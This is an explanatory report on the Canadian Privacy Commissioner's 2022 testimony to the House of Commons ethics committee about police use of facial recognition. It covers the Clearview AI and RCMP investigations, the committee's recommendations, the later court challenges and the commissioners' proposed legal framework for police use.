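# The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's testimony to the House of Commons ethics committee on facial recognition, 2022

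## The Clearview AI investigations and the committee's study

On 2 May 2022, Daniel Therrien, then the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI) that Canada needed a law on police use of facial recognition technology (FRT). This software compares images of faces to confirm or discover someone's identity. Therrien led the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), the federal privacy regulator, which reports to Parliament rather than to a minister. In 2021, the OPC had found that Clearview AI, a US company that copied billions of face images from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them, had broken Canadian privacy law. It had also found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, had broken the law by using the tool. ETHI heard Therrien as part of a wider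 study of FRT, and its October 2022 report made 19 recommendations.

*Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, describes two broad categories of FRT systems. A one-to-one system compares a face with stored images of a single known person to check whether they match, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner. A one-to-many system, the kind Clearview AI sold, compares a face with a database of different people, such as a collection of mugshots, to identify a stranger, who usually does not know about the search.

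### The OPC's two laws and its limited powers

Canada has two federal privacy statutes. The Privacy Act covers federal government institutions, including the RCMP. The federal government was still reviewing that Act in 2026, when FIPA (2026), a privacy and freedom-of-information association in British Columbia, made a submission on it. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) covers businesses, mainly in provinces without their own private-sector privacy law. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have such laws, and each has a regulator to apply them. Provincial and municipal police forces also come under provincial jurisdiction. The OPC therefore conducted two investigations involving the same search tool, one under each federal statute, and had no jurisdiction over many of the police officers who tried it.

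In 2022 the OPC could investigate, publish findings and recommend changes under either statute, but it could not order anyone to comply. If a company refused, the OPC had to go to court. Therrien (2022), in a *Letter to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, gave the example of Facebook, which had rejected the OPC's recommendations after an earlier investigation. The OPC was asking the Federal Court for a binding order, and Facebook had responded by challenging the investigation itself in court. Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, could prohibit a biometric database from coming into service or order its destruction without going to court.

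### The finding against Clearview AI

Press reports in January and February 2020 revealed how Clearview built its database and that Canadian police were using it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) and the regulators of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia opened a joint investigation that February. They published the results on 2 February 2021 in the OPC's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021).

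Clearview's software crawled public web pages, including social media, and copied every image that appeared to contain a face, along with the page's title and link. A neural network converted each face into a vector, a list of 512 numbers describing its features. When a client uploaded a photograph, the software computed a vector for the face, compared it with the stored vectors and returned matching images with links to their sources. The database held more than three billion images, including some of children, and Clearview kept images even after their sources were no longer online. Nobody knows how many of the people in the database were in Canada, because the company did not record which country images came from. Because the copying was indiscriminate, the regulators inferred that the database held millions of Canadian images. Clients in Canada had opened 48 accounts and run thousands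 of searches, though only the RCMP had paid.

The first of the regulators' two main findings was that Clearview needed people's express consent and had never asked for it. They reasoned that facial biometrics are sensitive and almost impossible to change, and that people who post a holiday picture do not expect a company to use it to identify them. Clearview relied on an exception for "publicly available" information. It argued that a public blog or social media page is a publication like a magazine or newspaper, and that a narrower reading would infringe its freedom of expression. The regulators answered that the PIPEDA regulations list the sources that count as publicly available, and that social media are not among them. They read the exception narrowly because Canadian courts treat privacy statutes as quasi-constitutional. Even on Clearview's reading, the exception would not have covered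 many of the images, because it applies only where the individual provided the information, and other people upload many of the pictures on the web.

The regulators' second finding was that Clearview had collected personal information for inappropriate purposes. PIPEDA allows a business to collect such information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even when people consent. Clearview used the images for something unrelated to the reasons people had posted them, often to those people's detriment, and it exposed millions who would never be connected to a crime to the risk of a false match or a data breach. The regulators called this mass surveillance by a private company.

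Clearview disputed nearly all of this. It argued that Canadian law did not apply to a company operating in the United States and that its tool helped police solve murders and child exploitation cases. It said it only supplied possible matches for officers to judge, like a witness at a police line-up, and that a search did no more harm than looking up someone's name on Google. The regulators accepted that FRT can help with serious crimes, but held that Clearview's own purpose was commercial and that a private company does not gain police powers by selling to the police.

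The commissioners ran no technical tests and made no finding on accuracy. They noted research by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which false positives, matches between two different people, were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. Clearview had produced a test showing 100% accuracy, but the American Civil Liberties Union, whose method the company said it had followed, called the test misleading. The technology was improving quickly. Nestor Maslej, a researcher at Stanford University, told the committee in 2022 that the best algorithms had reached an error rate of 0.1% on some tests. Better accuracy would address the concern about misidentification, but it would not change either finding against Clearview, because neither depends on the tool making mistakes.

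The regulators recommended that Clearview stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting images of people there and delete those it had. The company had already left the Canadian market in July 2020, and said it was "prepared to consider" staying out for two more years if the regulators suspended their investigation and published nothing. The regulators published anyway. Clearview did not commit to any of the recommendations, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) could not compel it to follow them. In December 2021, the OPC noted that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office had announced a provisional intent to fine the company £17 million and order it to delete British data.

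### The special report on the RCMP

The second investigation began with a complaint from Charlie Angus, a member of Parliament, who feared that police might use such a tool to identify Indigenous and other protesters. On 29 January 2020 the OPC asked the RCMP whether it was using Clearview, and the RCMP said no. The next month, news broke that Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP, had been stolen, and the force acknowledged that it had been using the service. It had bought two licences in October 2019, and its members also had 17 free trial accounts.

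Therrien sent the findings to Parliament on 10 June 2021 in a special report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021). The main finding concerns section 4 of the Privacy Act, which lets a government institution collect personal information only if it "relates directly to an operating program or activity". The OPC concluded that the program or activity must itself be lawful, and that section 4 does not permit an institution to collect information from a supplier who gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP rejected this reading of the law.

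The report also found that the RCMP could not reliably tell when its members began collecting personal information in new ways. The force had promised the OPC to complete a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of a program's privacy risks and how to reduce them, before deploying FRT. Eight months after the first searches, it had filled in only the checklist used to decide whether an assessment is necessary, and it could not account for most of the searches that Clearview had logged. The OPC recommended that the RCMP take 12 months to set up training, tracking of new kinds of collection, checkpoints for legal review, timely assessments and controls on what staff may collect, all of which would apply to any new technology. It classed the complaint as well-founded and, because the RCMP agreed to carry out the recommendations, conditionally resolved. It did not decide whether the searches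 had breached the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

The same document contained draft guidance for police forces on FRT, written with the provincial and territorial commissioners, and opened a consultation on it.

### The committee's study

ETHI unanimously adopted the motion for the study on 13 December 2021 and later cited the two investigations in its report as the reason. It held nine public meetings between 21 March and 16 June 2022 and received eight briefs. The committee reported 33 witnesses, counting André Boileau of the RCMP and Colin Stairs of the Toronto Police Service twice because each appeared on two days. Academics, civil liberties groups, police, privacy regulators and Microsoft all testified. Facebook and Google declined invitations, and Amazon accepted but could not attend after a schedule change. Clearview AI is not on the witness list, so the committee learned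 the company's side mainly from its customers and regulators.

The October 2022 report groups its 19 recommendations by subject. Four follow the chapter on particular uses of FRT, six follow the chapter on accountability and government purchasing, and nine, including a call for a moratorium, follow the chapter on legislation. The committee asked the government for a formal response.

### The OPC before the committee

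The study's witness list shows the Office of the Privacy Commissioner appearing only on 2 May 2022, but Therrien and his successor also spoke to the committee about facial recognition on other days.

Therrien first appeared on the subject on 10 May 2021, before the previous Parliament's ETHI, which had its own study of the same name. The members questioned him on his office's budget for an hour and then turned to FRT. The RCMP investigation was not yet complete, so Therrien (2021), in *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, concentrated on Clearview and on Bill C-11, the government's proposed replacement for PIPEDA's privacy rules. He objected that the bill gave more weight to commercial interests than the existing law did, and that its new fines would not cover either violation he had found at Clearview. He also admitted that commentators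 other than the company thought the regulators' purpose finding gave business interests too little weight. The bill would have strengthened their argument. Asked about border controls, he said he "would not start from the premise" of a complete ban, even in policing, according to openparliament.ca's transcript, *Evidence of meeting #34 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

A year later, Therrien had the RCMP findings and the results of the consultation. On 2 May 2022 he testified alongside Patricia Kosseim and Diane Poitras, who headed the Ontario and Quebec regulators. David Weinkauf, a senior technology analyst at the OPC, accompanied him. Therrien's opening statement, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2022), dealt only with law enforcement. In it he announced the final version of the police guidance and presented a four-part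 proposal for legislation that the federal, provincial and territorial commissioners had issued jointly that morning. He told members that about 30 groups and individuals had written to the OPC during the consultation, and that he had met several times with the RCMP and the Canadian Association of Chiefs of Police. All of them thought the existing law was inadequate, but they disagreed on what should replace it, which left the choice to legislators (*Evidence*, 2022).

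Damien Kurek, a Conservative member, asked for examples of good practice abroad. Therrien supplied them in his letter of 13 May 2022:

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Status in May 2022 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Artificial Intelligence Act | Proposed | Bans some harmful uses of AI; requires risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and prior assessment for high-risk uses, including biometric identification |
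| European Union | General Data Protection Regulation | In force | Prohibits processing of biometric data unless specific legal grounds apply |
| United States | Fourth Amendment Is Not for Sale Act | Bill | Stops data brokers selling personal information to police without court oversight; bars public agencies from using illegally obtained data |
| United States | Algorithmic Accountability Act | Bill | Requires companies to assess automated decision systems for bias and effectiveness |
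| Utah | Governmental Use of Facial Recognition Technology | Enacted | Requires government bodies to notify people when capturing images for possible use with FRT, and to give 30 days' notice before the use |
| Illinois | Biometric Information Privacy Act | Enacted | Forbids companies to sell or profit from biometric information |

He also mentioned Washington State's law and Quebec's, which Poitras had described at the hearing. The Fourth Amendment bill is closest to the Clearview case, since it would have put into statute much the same rule that the OPC had drawn from section 4. But it and the other federal American measure were only bills, and the EU did not adopt its AI Act until 2024. In the letter, he offered these as ideas worth considering and did not say which of them Canada should copy. ETHI drew on the letter for the part of its report about other jurisdictions.

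In response to other requests from members, Therrien reported that the RCMP appeared to be on track to carry out the 2021 recommendations by 30 June 2022. He knew of no government institution making operational use of IntelCenter, another company with a facial recognition database. He confirmed that the RCMP had given his investigators no contract with Clearview beyond the company's general terms of service, code of conduct and privacy policy. The RCMP maintained that its licences had no other terms.

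Therrien made his last appearance as Commissioner on 2 June 2022, while the FRT study was still under way, but he appeared to discuss privacy law reform in general and not as part of the study. In his opening statement, *Commissioner Therrien makes final appearance before the Standing Committee* (2022), he cited the Clearview and RCMP cases as examples of real harm, along with the Cambridge Analytica scandal and a Statistics Canada plan to collect citizens' financial records. He asked for the power to issue orders, impose substantial fines and audit organizations without waiting for a complaint, all of which his office had lacked against Clearview. He pointed out that regulators in Quebec, Ontario and British Columbia could already issue orders.

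Philippe Dufresne, Therrien's successor, appeared before ETHI on 8 August 2022 in a separate study of the tools the RCMP used to extract data covertly from phones and computers. Dufresne (2022) addressed those tools in *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, and facial recognition came up only in passing. Recalling members' questions to Therrien about it, he said that to his knowledge "this is not something that is used by government institutions", but that such technology needed careful study for its effects on privacy (openparliament.ca, 2022). He may have meant IntelCenter, since his wording is close to that of Therrien's letter; as a statement about all facial recognition, it would be hard to reconcile with the RCMP case. Ritchie reported in *Stronger, modernized privacy laws sought* that Dufresne's main request that day was for a legal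 duty to carry out privacy impact assessments when new technology could affect the public. Therrien returned that month for the same study, but as a private individual.

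## Whether police may use data that a supplier collected unlawfully

The RCMP agreed in 2021 to carry out the OPC's recommendations, but it did not accept that it had broken the law. One of its officials repeated that position to ETHI in late April 2022. The following Monday, Ryan Williams, a Conservative member, asked Therrien whether the force's reasons had any merit (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence, Number 018*, 2022).

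### The argument from section 4

Therrien started from the joint finding that Clearview had collected its images unlawfully. He argued that a federal institution may not hire a company to do what the law forbids the institution to do itself. Otherwise, he told Williams, the institution could avoid the law that governs it simply by signing a contract. He concluded that section 4 of the Privacy Act implicitly requires an institution to check that a supplier acted lawfully before using the supplier's data. The RCMP had not checked, so its own collection was unlawful too.

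The RCMP replied that section 4 does not mention suppliers. Therrien conceded this. In what he called "a lawyerly answer", he said that the duty was implicit but that there was "some credible basis" for the RCMP's position, and that Parliament should amend the law to remove the ambiguity. He wanted the amendment to bind every government institution, not only the RCMP. When Matthew Green, a New Democrat, raised the dispute later in the meeting, Therrien again urged members to close the loophole.

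Therrien's argument has another difficulty. Clearview broke a consent rule that binds businesses, not police. The principle about contracting therefore helps him only if the RCMP could not lawfully have copied the images itself, and the force might dispute that too. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition that follows national security policy, told the committee that the RCMP already scrapes information about people from the internet and stores it, and would claim a right to do so. On this point, though, the wording of section 4 supports Therrien, because it is hard to see how Clearview's images, mostly of people with no connection to any crime, could relate directly to a police program.

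A court could settle the question, but the commissioners did not expect one to do so soon. None of the three who testified on 2 May knew of a Canadian prosecution in which FRT had led to a violation of Charter rights, and Patricia Kosseim, the Ontario commissioner, thought case law might take several years. Williams asked whether convictions could be overturned because of Clearview. Therrien called that speculative, since he assumed that officers investigated further after a match and that prosecutors presented evidence under the normal rules. Gordon Sage, who ran the RCMP's Sensitive and Specialized Investigative Services, later told members that the force's use of FRT had never resulted in a prosecution in Canada. If so, no accused person has had the chance to challenge a Clearview search by the RCMP at trial, which strengthens the case for an amendment.

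### Recommendations 1 and 17

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI) recommended the amendment Therrien wanted, citing the Commissioner's comments on section 4 as a reason. Recommendation 1 called on the government to change section 4 so that an institution would have to make sure that "any third party" supplying it with personal information acts lawfully.

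The committee's wording is broader than Therrien's request, which concerned what institutions buy from the private sector. "Any third party" would also cover companies that offer free trials, as Clearview did, and perhaps informants and foreign police forces. The recommendation leaves open how much checking is enough and which country's law applies, which matters when a supplier maintains, as Clearview does, that Canadian law does not apply to it. An institution would also have to judge suppliers that no regulator has examined. René Villemure of the Bloc Québécois asked about Palantir, an American data company that he described as a current federal supplier. Therrien said his office was very concerned about Palantir's practices but had not investigated them.

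In Recommendation 17, which concerns suppliers, the committee called for both federal privacy statutes to prohibit anyone from capturing images of Canadians, on the internet or in public spaces, to fill facial recognition databases or "artificial intelligence algorithms". James Bezan, a Conservative, had asked the commissioners whether Parliament should ban the scraping of social media, given that police sometimes have good reasons to use facial recognition. Therrien answered that scraping people's data regardless of their privacy settings would be unlawful, and added that "Even for a serious crime, that should not be possible." Kosseim agreed.

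In Therrien's view, much of what Recommendation 17 would prohibit is already illegal. An explicit ban would still be useful, because it would leave no room for Clearview's argument that images on social media are "publicly available". As written, the recommendation has no exception for people who consent, and it could also cover developers who train any kind of AI system on photographs of Canadians. It would not obviously affect the Toronto Police Service, which compares stills from crime scenes with police mugshots.

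Sage supplied the best argument against such a strict rule. He told the committee that FRT had helped to find a sexually exploited child after traditional methods had failed for nine or ten years. A child victim is unlikely to appear in a collection of mugshots, so searching images from the web may be the only method that works. Therrien named missing children and serious crime as the most important examples of acceptable police use of FRT, but he would not let police rely on an unlawful database even in those cases. Under that rule, police might fail to identify some victims they could otherwise have identified. If Parliament found that unacceptable, it would have to write an exception into Recommendation 17 and decide who could build the database and who could search it.

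### How the RCMP used Clearview

Sage believed that an investigator at the National Child Exploitation Crime Centre, an RCMP unit, had obtained the first Clearview licence. The centre's work was the easiest use of the tool to defend, but the force had little control over the purchase. The director general at the time did not know about it. No policy covered such purchases, and Sage said members could obtain licences "as they saw fit". Nobody checked beforehand whether the tool complied with the Charter or reviewed its ethics, and the force reprimanded no one.

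According to Sage, the RCMP used the technology in only three investigations. In two, the centre identified victims in Canada. In the third, the RCMP worked with foreign police to track a fugitive abroad. The OPC's 2021 investigation had linked only 6% of the RCMP's searches to the centre's identification of victims, and the RCMP could not account for about 85%. Sage explained the difference by telling the committee that the 6% were searches for the three cases and that the 85% were tests, in which many members ran photographs of themselves or of celebrities.

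His explanation is possible, but the numbers do not fit it well. The OPC's 6% covered victim identification, so it is unclear where the search for the fugitive was counted. The two percentages also add up to only 91, which leaves roughly one search in eleven in neither group. If Sage was right, members ran about 14 tests for every search in an investigation. The RCMP had not given the OPC this explanation for most of the searches when investigators asked, and an explanation given a year later is weaker evidence than a log made at the time.

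Therrien gave a third figure on 2 May. When Williams asked how many convictions had relied on Clearview, Therrien said he did not know but believed the RCMP had used the tool "in the tens of cases". He was speaking from memory and may have meant searches, since a single investigation can require many. If he meant investigations, his figure contradicts Sage's.

Who was right about the figures makes little difference to the section 4 dispute, because an officer who uploads an actor's picture to test the software still receives images that Clearview copied without consent, and may receive pictures of strangers who look similar. The figures matter more to whether the RCMP can be trusted, because it was asking Parliament to accept its description of how it uses FRT.

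The RCMP's description changed again during the study. Paul Boudreau, the acting deputy commissioner for specialized policing, said that the force had used facial recognition "for a very long time" but was not using newer technology like Clearview's. Sage told members that Clearview's was the only FRT the force had used, and that it had stopped using it in July 2020. Therrien said on 2 May that the OPC knew of no other system in use at the RCMP, though he found the force's account of when it uses FRT rather ambiguous. On 21 July 2022, after the hearings had ended, the RCMP wrote to the committee to clarify its testimony and disclosed that it was using two more tools with facial recognition, Spotlight and Traffic Jam. Both search open websites to help police identify victims of sexual exploitation and human trafficking, and missing people at risk of exploitation.

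The disclosure is hard to reconcile with Sage's testimony that the force, unfortunately, could not use FRT to identify victims of child exploitation, and that he was waiting for an internal assessment before asking to do so. The disclosure also shows how much the OPC depended on what the RCMP chose to tell it. No regulator had found that Spotlight or Traffic Jam collected data unlawfully, but tools that search the open web raise the same question about the supplier's conduct as Clearview did.

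McSorley said that another supplier, IntelCenter, offered more than 700,000 images of people it associated with terrorism and said it had gathered them online. Sage replied that the force had tried the company's facial recognition software only internally, never in an investigation, and that the RCMP's British Columbia division stopped using it in March 2018 after learning that it was not approved for operational use. That was more than a year before the RCMP bought its Clearview licences. In its report, the committee described RCMP officials as very reluctant to give complete answers and noted that many of its members had found them evasive.

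### The National Technologies Onboarding Program

The RCMP's practical response to the OPC was the National Technologies Onboarding Program, an internal review meant to assess new tools before members use them in operations or investigations. Roch Séguin, a director in the force's technical operations branch, told the committee the program included training, a search for gaps in policy, an assessment based on questionnaires, an inventory of technologies and a plan for informing the public. Boudreau said the program examined each tool from a legal, ethical and privacy perspective. The RCMP had also placed one of its members in the OPC's office and was asking the OPC to send an employee in return.

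Therrien thought the work was going in the right direction, but slowly. He told Leah Gazan, a New Democrat, that the RCMP was unlikely to meet the 12-month deadline, although he saw "a genuine effort". He said the structure existed, but the force was still working out details such as what to teach officers. His letter to the committee eleven days later was more optimistic. Séguin expected the program to be in place by June, but warned that staff might not be trained by then.

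In its July 2022 letter, the RCMP said the program was in a "preliminary operational state", with 31 new technologies submitted for review. The force was already using Spotlight and Traffic Jam, although neither had yet been through the program. The OPC had wanted the program to ensure that someone checked a tool's legality before officers relied on it, and it did not yet do that.

Even a complete program would not resolve the disagreement over section 4. The RCMP promised to review its suppliers as a matter of policy but denied that the statute required it to, and it could change that policy. Other federal institutions had made no such promise. An amendment along the lines of Recommendation 1 would legally require all federal institutions, including the RCMP, to review their suppliers.

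### Binding decisions and penalties

Williams also asked whether the OPC's rulings on violations of the Privacy Act should be binding, since the RCMP seemed to have ignored them. Therrien said they should, and that his office had recommended this many times. Under the existing law, the RCMP could reject the finding without having to challenge it anywhere. If the OPC could issue orders, an institution that disagreed with one would have to comply or ask a court to overturn it, and the court would then probably have to interpret section 4.

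The committee put more emphasis on punishment. In Recommendation 4, it asked the government to set out clear penalties for police who break future rules on FRT. In Recommendation 16, it asked the government to strengthen the Commissioner's power to levy "meaningful penalties" on government institutions and companies whose use of FRT violates either federal privacy statute. The National Council of Canadian Muslims had called for clear penalties for agencies that break privacy rules, and several other witnesses wanted the Commissioner to be able to issue orders and impose heavy fines.

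Therrien had been less interested in punishing the RCMP. When Bezan asked about penalties, he said he knew of no sanctions and preferred to see the case as a failure of the institution, not of individuals. His emphasis seems right for a police force. A fine on the RCMP would come out of public money and might change little, whereas an order could make the force stop using a tool or delete what it had collected. A large fine is more likely to work against a company that profits from scraping. The committee included a power to make orders in its recommendation for a moratorium, but only for overseeing FRT, while Therrien wanted binding decisions under the Privacy Act as a whole.

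### The provincial orders against Clearview in court

Three provincial regulators already had the power to issue binding orders, which Therrien was asking for. In December 2021, after Clearview declined to follow the joint investigation's recommendations, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec each issued a binding order against it. The British Columbia commissioner told the company to stop offering its service in the province, to stop collecting, using and disclosing residents' personal information, and to make best efforts to delete what it had collected without consent. In Quebec, the Commission d'accès à l'information's *La Commission ordonne à Clearview AI de cesser ses pratiques* gave Clearview 90 days to destroy the facial vectors it had created without consent. Clearview challenged all three orders.

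Clearview AI told the Supreme Court of British Columbia that the provincial commissioner's demands were "impossible" to carry out, according to *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software to comply* (2025), by the law firm Torys. The court dismissed the company's challenge on 18 December 2024. The settlement of a lawsuit in Illinois had weakened Clearview's argument. In that settlement, the company had agreed to take steps to stop acquiring Illinois residents' facial data and to block clients from searching the data it held on them. Clearview told the commissioner that it could not take similar steps in British Columbia but did not explain why, Canadian Lawyer reported.

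Clearview lost again on 18 February 2026, when the Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed its appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). According to the law firm Osler, Clearview argued that the province had no constitutional power to regulate it, that the commissioner had misread the "publicly available" exception and wrongly judged the company's purpose unreasonable, and that the order was unnecessary, unenforceable or too broad. The court rejected the constitutional argument because Clearview's online business gave it a "real and substantial connection" to British Columbia, even though it had stopped marketing there. Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026) confirms that the order still stands, including the duty to make best efforts to stop collecting data and to delete it.

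The result in Alberta was more mixed. Mondaq's *Clearview AI v. Alberta* explains that the Court of King's Bench found the commissioner's narrow reading of "publicly available" reasonable. But the court also accepted part of Clearview's argument that so narrow an exception infringes freedom of expression. In Quebec, Diane Poitras, the head of the commission, told ETHI in 2022 that Clearview disputed her authority over an American company and all of her legal conclusions. Four years after her testimony, the Court of Quebec had not decided the challenge, though it had granted the company part of a confidentiality order in March 2025, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*.

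These cases support Therrien's premise that Clearview collected its images unlawfully, and the British Columbia rulings make it harder for a foreign supplier to claim that Canadian privacy law does not apply to it. The cases do not settle whether the RCMP broke the law, because the courts were applying provincial statutes to a company and did not have to interpret section 4 of the federal Privacy Act.

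Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for leave to appeal in the British Columbia case on 20 April 2026 and filed its final reply on 1 June, according to the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). As of 4 June, the court had not decided whether to hear the appeal.

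## Which police uses the law should allow, and who should check them

An amended section 4 would stop the government from obtaining unlawfully collected images, but it would not set out what police may do with lawfully collected ones. A force that held only mugshots could still search them for a murderer, a shoplifter or the people at a demonstration. Therrien and the privacy regulators of all ten provinces and three territories wanted a statute that would distinguish these uses, and they described it in a joint statement, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Recommended legal framework for police agencies’ use of facial recognition* (2022). They pointed out that federal law already governs how police collect, use and destroy DNA samples, fingerprints and mugshots, but that no comparable law covers FRT.

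### The consultation

The consultation that the commissioners opened in June 2021 drew 29 written submissions from individuals, civil society, universities, governments, police, lawyers and industry. That autumn, the OPC met with police forces, civil society groups, organizations representing marginalized communities, and human rights commissions. The Ontario regulator held a round table, and the British Columbia and Quebec regulators spoke to police in their provinces.

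Therrien testified that everyone found the law inadequate. According to the commissioners' written summary, which is slightly more cautious, a large majority saw gaps in the law and wanted new legislation specifically on police use of FRT. Most respondents from civil society, universities, government and the legal profession wanted an independent oversight body, some outright prohibitions, and a requirement that police justify each use beforehand. Police respondents wanted the rules to vary with the risk of each use. They also warned that a duty to delete images could destroy evidence that might clear an accused person. Privacy International, a British campaign group that made a joint submission with the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, raised the more basic question of whether FRT has any role in policing.

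The commissioners assumed that facial recognition has some police uses the law should allow. Their proposal gave civil society groups the oversight body and prohibitions they wanted, and gave police limits that depend partly on risk.

### The interim guidance

On the same day, the commissioners released the final version of their advice to police, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies*. The guidance explains the duties police already have, while the joint statement describes a law that Parliament and the provincial legislatures had yet to pass. The commissioners did not rule on whether any particular use is legal, and they warned police not to read the guidance as approval.

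They advised police forces to get a legal opinion before starting a program and to confirm their legal authority for every step, from training the algorithm to collecting the photograph they search with. Kosseim (2022), in *ETHI Opening Statement*, told the committee that such authority "cannot be assumed".

A facial recognition system gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the pairs that score above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, so the commissioners' guidance told police to set it according to the harm each kind of error would cause. They also said that a trained officer other than the investigator who asked for the search should review a match before anyone acts on it. Even with this review, they warned, people tend to trust a computer's results too much.

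Many respondents found the draft too general to be useful. The commissioners kept the general approach and promised to add advice on particular uses later. Ontario's regulator issued such advice in 2024 for searches of mugshot databases, but noted that the lawfulness of such programs was still unresolved, according to Biometric Update's *Ontario privacy commissioner addresses police facial recognition mugshot programs*.

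### The four elements

The proposed law would list the purposes for which police may use FRT and prohibit all others. The commissioners suggested limiting its use in investigations to serious crimes, and possibly also allowing searches for missing people and some administrative tasks, such as blurring faces in video before its release. Regardless of purpose, police could not use FRT to monitor people at peaceful protests or to conduct mass surveillance, which the commissioners defined as monitoring a population or a large part of one. The law would also ban collecting faces indiscriminately for a database and restrict whose faces police may store, for example to people convicted of certain offences.

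Even for a purpose on the list, police would have to show that each deployment was strictly necessary to meet a specific need, and that its benefits justified its effects on individuals, on groups and on the general level of surveillance. As an example of proportionality, the commissioners wrote in the guidance that stopping a known terrorist plot can justify a greater intrusion than catching a minor vandal. This requirement would change the law for the RCMP, because section 4 of the Privacy Act contains no such test. Some provincial statutes require necessity, but elsewhere it is only a matter of policy or good practice.

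The third element the commissioners proposed was an independent body to oversee police use. Police would send it a privacy impact assessment before any planned use, and would either get its approval for the program or notify it in advance. The body would be able to inspect and audit programs on its own initiative. It would also be able to issue binding orders, which the OPC could not do in 2022.

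The commissioners also wanted the law to require rigorous testing of the matching software, human review of matches, and fixed retention periods. Police would not be allowed to keep images of bystanders, people they had cleared of suspicion, or people who had received a pardon. They would have to publish what each program does and how it handles personal information. The commissioners called for continuing consultation with Indigenous peoples and other groups that experience disproportionate policing.

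### Why principles were not enough

Canadian privacy statutes mostly set out broad principles and leave organizations to apply them. Lisa Hepfner, a Liberal member of the committee, asked Therrien how to write a law that would not need replacing whenever technology changed. He agreed that principles help a law last and said they should remain its foundation, but he thought facial recognition showed their limits. If the law required police only to be accountable, or to act when necessary and proportionate, they would have wide discretion to interpret those terms "in a way that suits their interests".

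The RCMP's testimony supports him. A week earlier, an RCMP representative told the committee that FRT use should be targeted and time-limited, nearly the same words the commissioners used in their statement. But the RCMP had not said clearly when it used FRT, so its agreement on the principle was little guide to what it would do in practice. A list of the crimes for which police may use FRT would be much harder to interpret loosely.

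Specific rules can be too narrow and too slow to change. A list drawn up in 2022 might omit a valuable use that nobody had thought of, and police would have to wait for Parliament to add it. The commissioners accepted this drawback because mistakes in policing can deprive people of their freedom. They also kept necessity and proportionality in the scheme, although Therrien had just told Hepfner that those words leave police a lot of discretion. His scheme would leave police less discretion, because the two principles could only narrow the list and an outside body would check how police applied them.

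### Testing the scheme on Therrien's examples

The joint proposal handles some of the uses Therrien discussed on 2 May better than others. The table shows six of them.

| Use | Therrien's view | Under the joint proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Finding missing children | Acceptable | Possible humanitarian purpose, with limits that match the risk |
| Investigating serious crime | Acceptable | Allowed if the law lists the crime and the use is targeted, based on intelligence and limited in time |
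| Investigating common theft | Doubtful | Prohibited, unless legislators class it as serious |
| Identifying people of concern at the border | Acceptable | Not addressed |
| Monitoring protesters | People should be free to demonstrate without mass surveillance, with very rare exceptions | Prohibited if the protest is peaceful |
| Reading emotions to sell products | Unacceptable | Outside a law on police |

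Police uses for serious crime and for theft are the easiest to separate, but someone has to define serious crime. The commissioners noted that some jurisdictions restrict certain investigative uses to violent crimes or to offences with a minimum prison sentence, but they left the Canadian definition to legislators. Colin Stairs said the Toronto police already reserved FRT for major crimes and major cases, which suggests such a limit is workable, though a force can change its own policy.

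The search for missing children needs its own rule. A missing child has no conviction and poses no threat, so neither of the commissioners' two example grounds for putting someone in a database would cover the child. Legislators would have to permit a separate database of missing people and decide when police must delete each face from it. They would also have to consider adults who have chosen to disappear, perhaps to escape a violent partner.

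Border checks fit the proposal least well. The commissioners wrote both documents for police, and the guidance expressly excludes border control. To find a wanted person among travellers, officers would have to scan everyone, which looks much like the mass surveillance the commissioners wanted to prohibit. Therrien considered the purpose compelling, so a law that covered the border would need either an exception for these checks or a definition of mass surveillance that excludes a single check where people already expect to identify themselves.

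The joint statement is stricter on protests than Therrien's testimony. He told René Villemure that people should be able to demonstrate without mass surveillance "except in extremely limited circumstances". The statement makes no such exception for peaceful protests. It leaves unclear what police may do when a few people at a peaceful protest commit a serious crime. The most natural reading is that police could later search for those people's faces, but could not scan the crowd in advance.

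Therrien opposed using facial recognition to detect emotions for marketing "or for whatever other purpose". A law covering only police would not stop a shop from doing this. He pointed members to the European Union's draft AI legislation, which would cover companies as well as governments.

### Program approval and warrants

James Bezan asked whether police should need a warrant or a minister's authorization, as they do for wiretaps. Therrien replied that the commissioners had categories of use in mind, not individual cases. He later gave the example of a police program to protect very important people in public places.

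Under the proposal, a police force that wanted such a program would first write a privacy impact assessment and discuss it with the regulator. The assessment would have to explain why ordinary protection was not enough, whose faces the system would look for, and what would happen to images of everyone else. If the regulator approved the program, officers could use it at multiple events without asking again each time. The regulator could later audit the program, investigate complaints, and order the force to stop a particular use.

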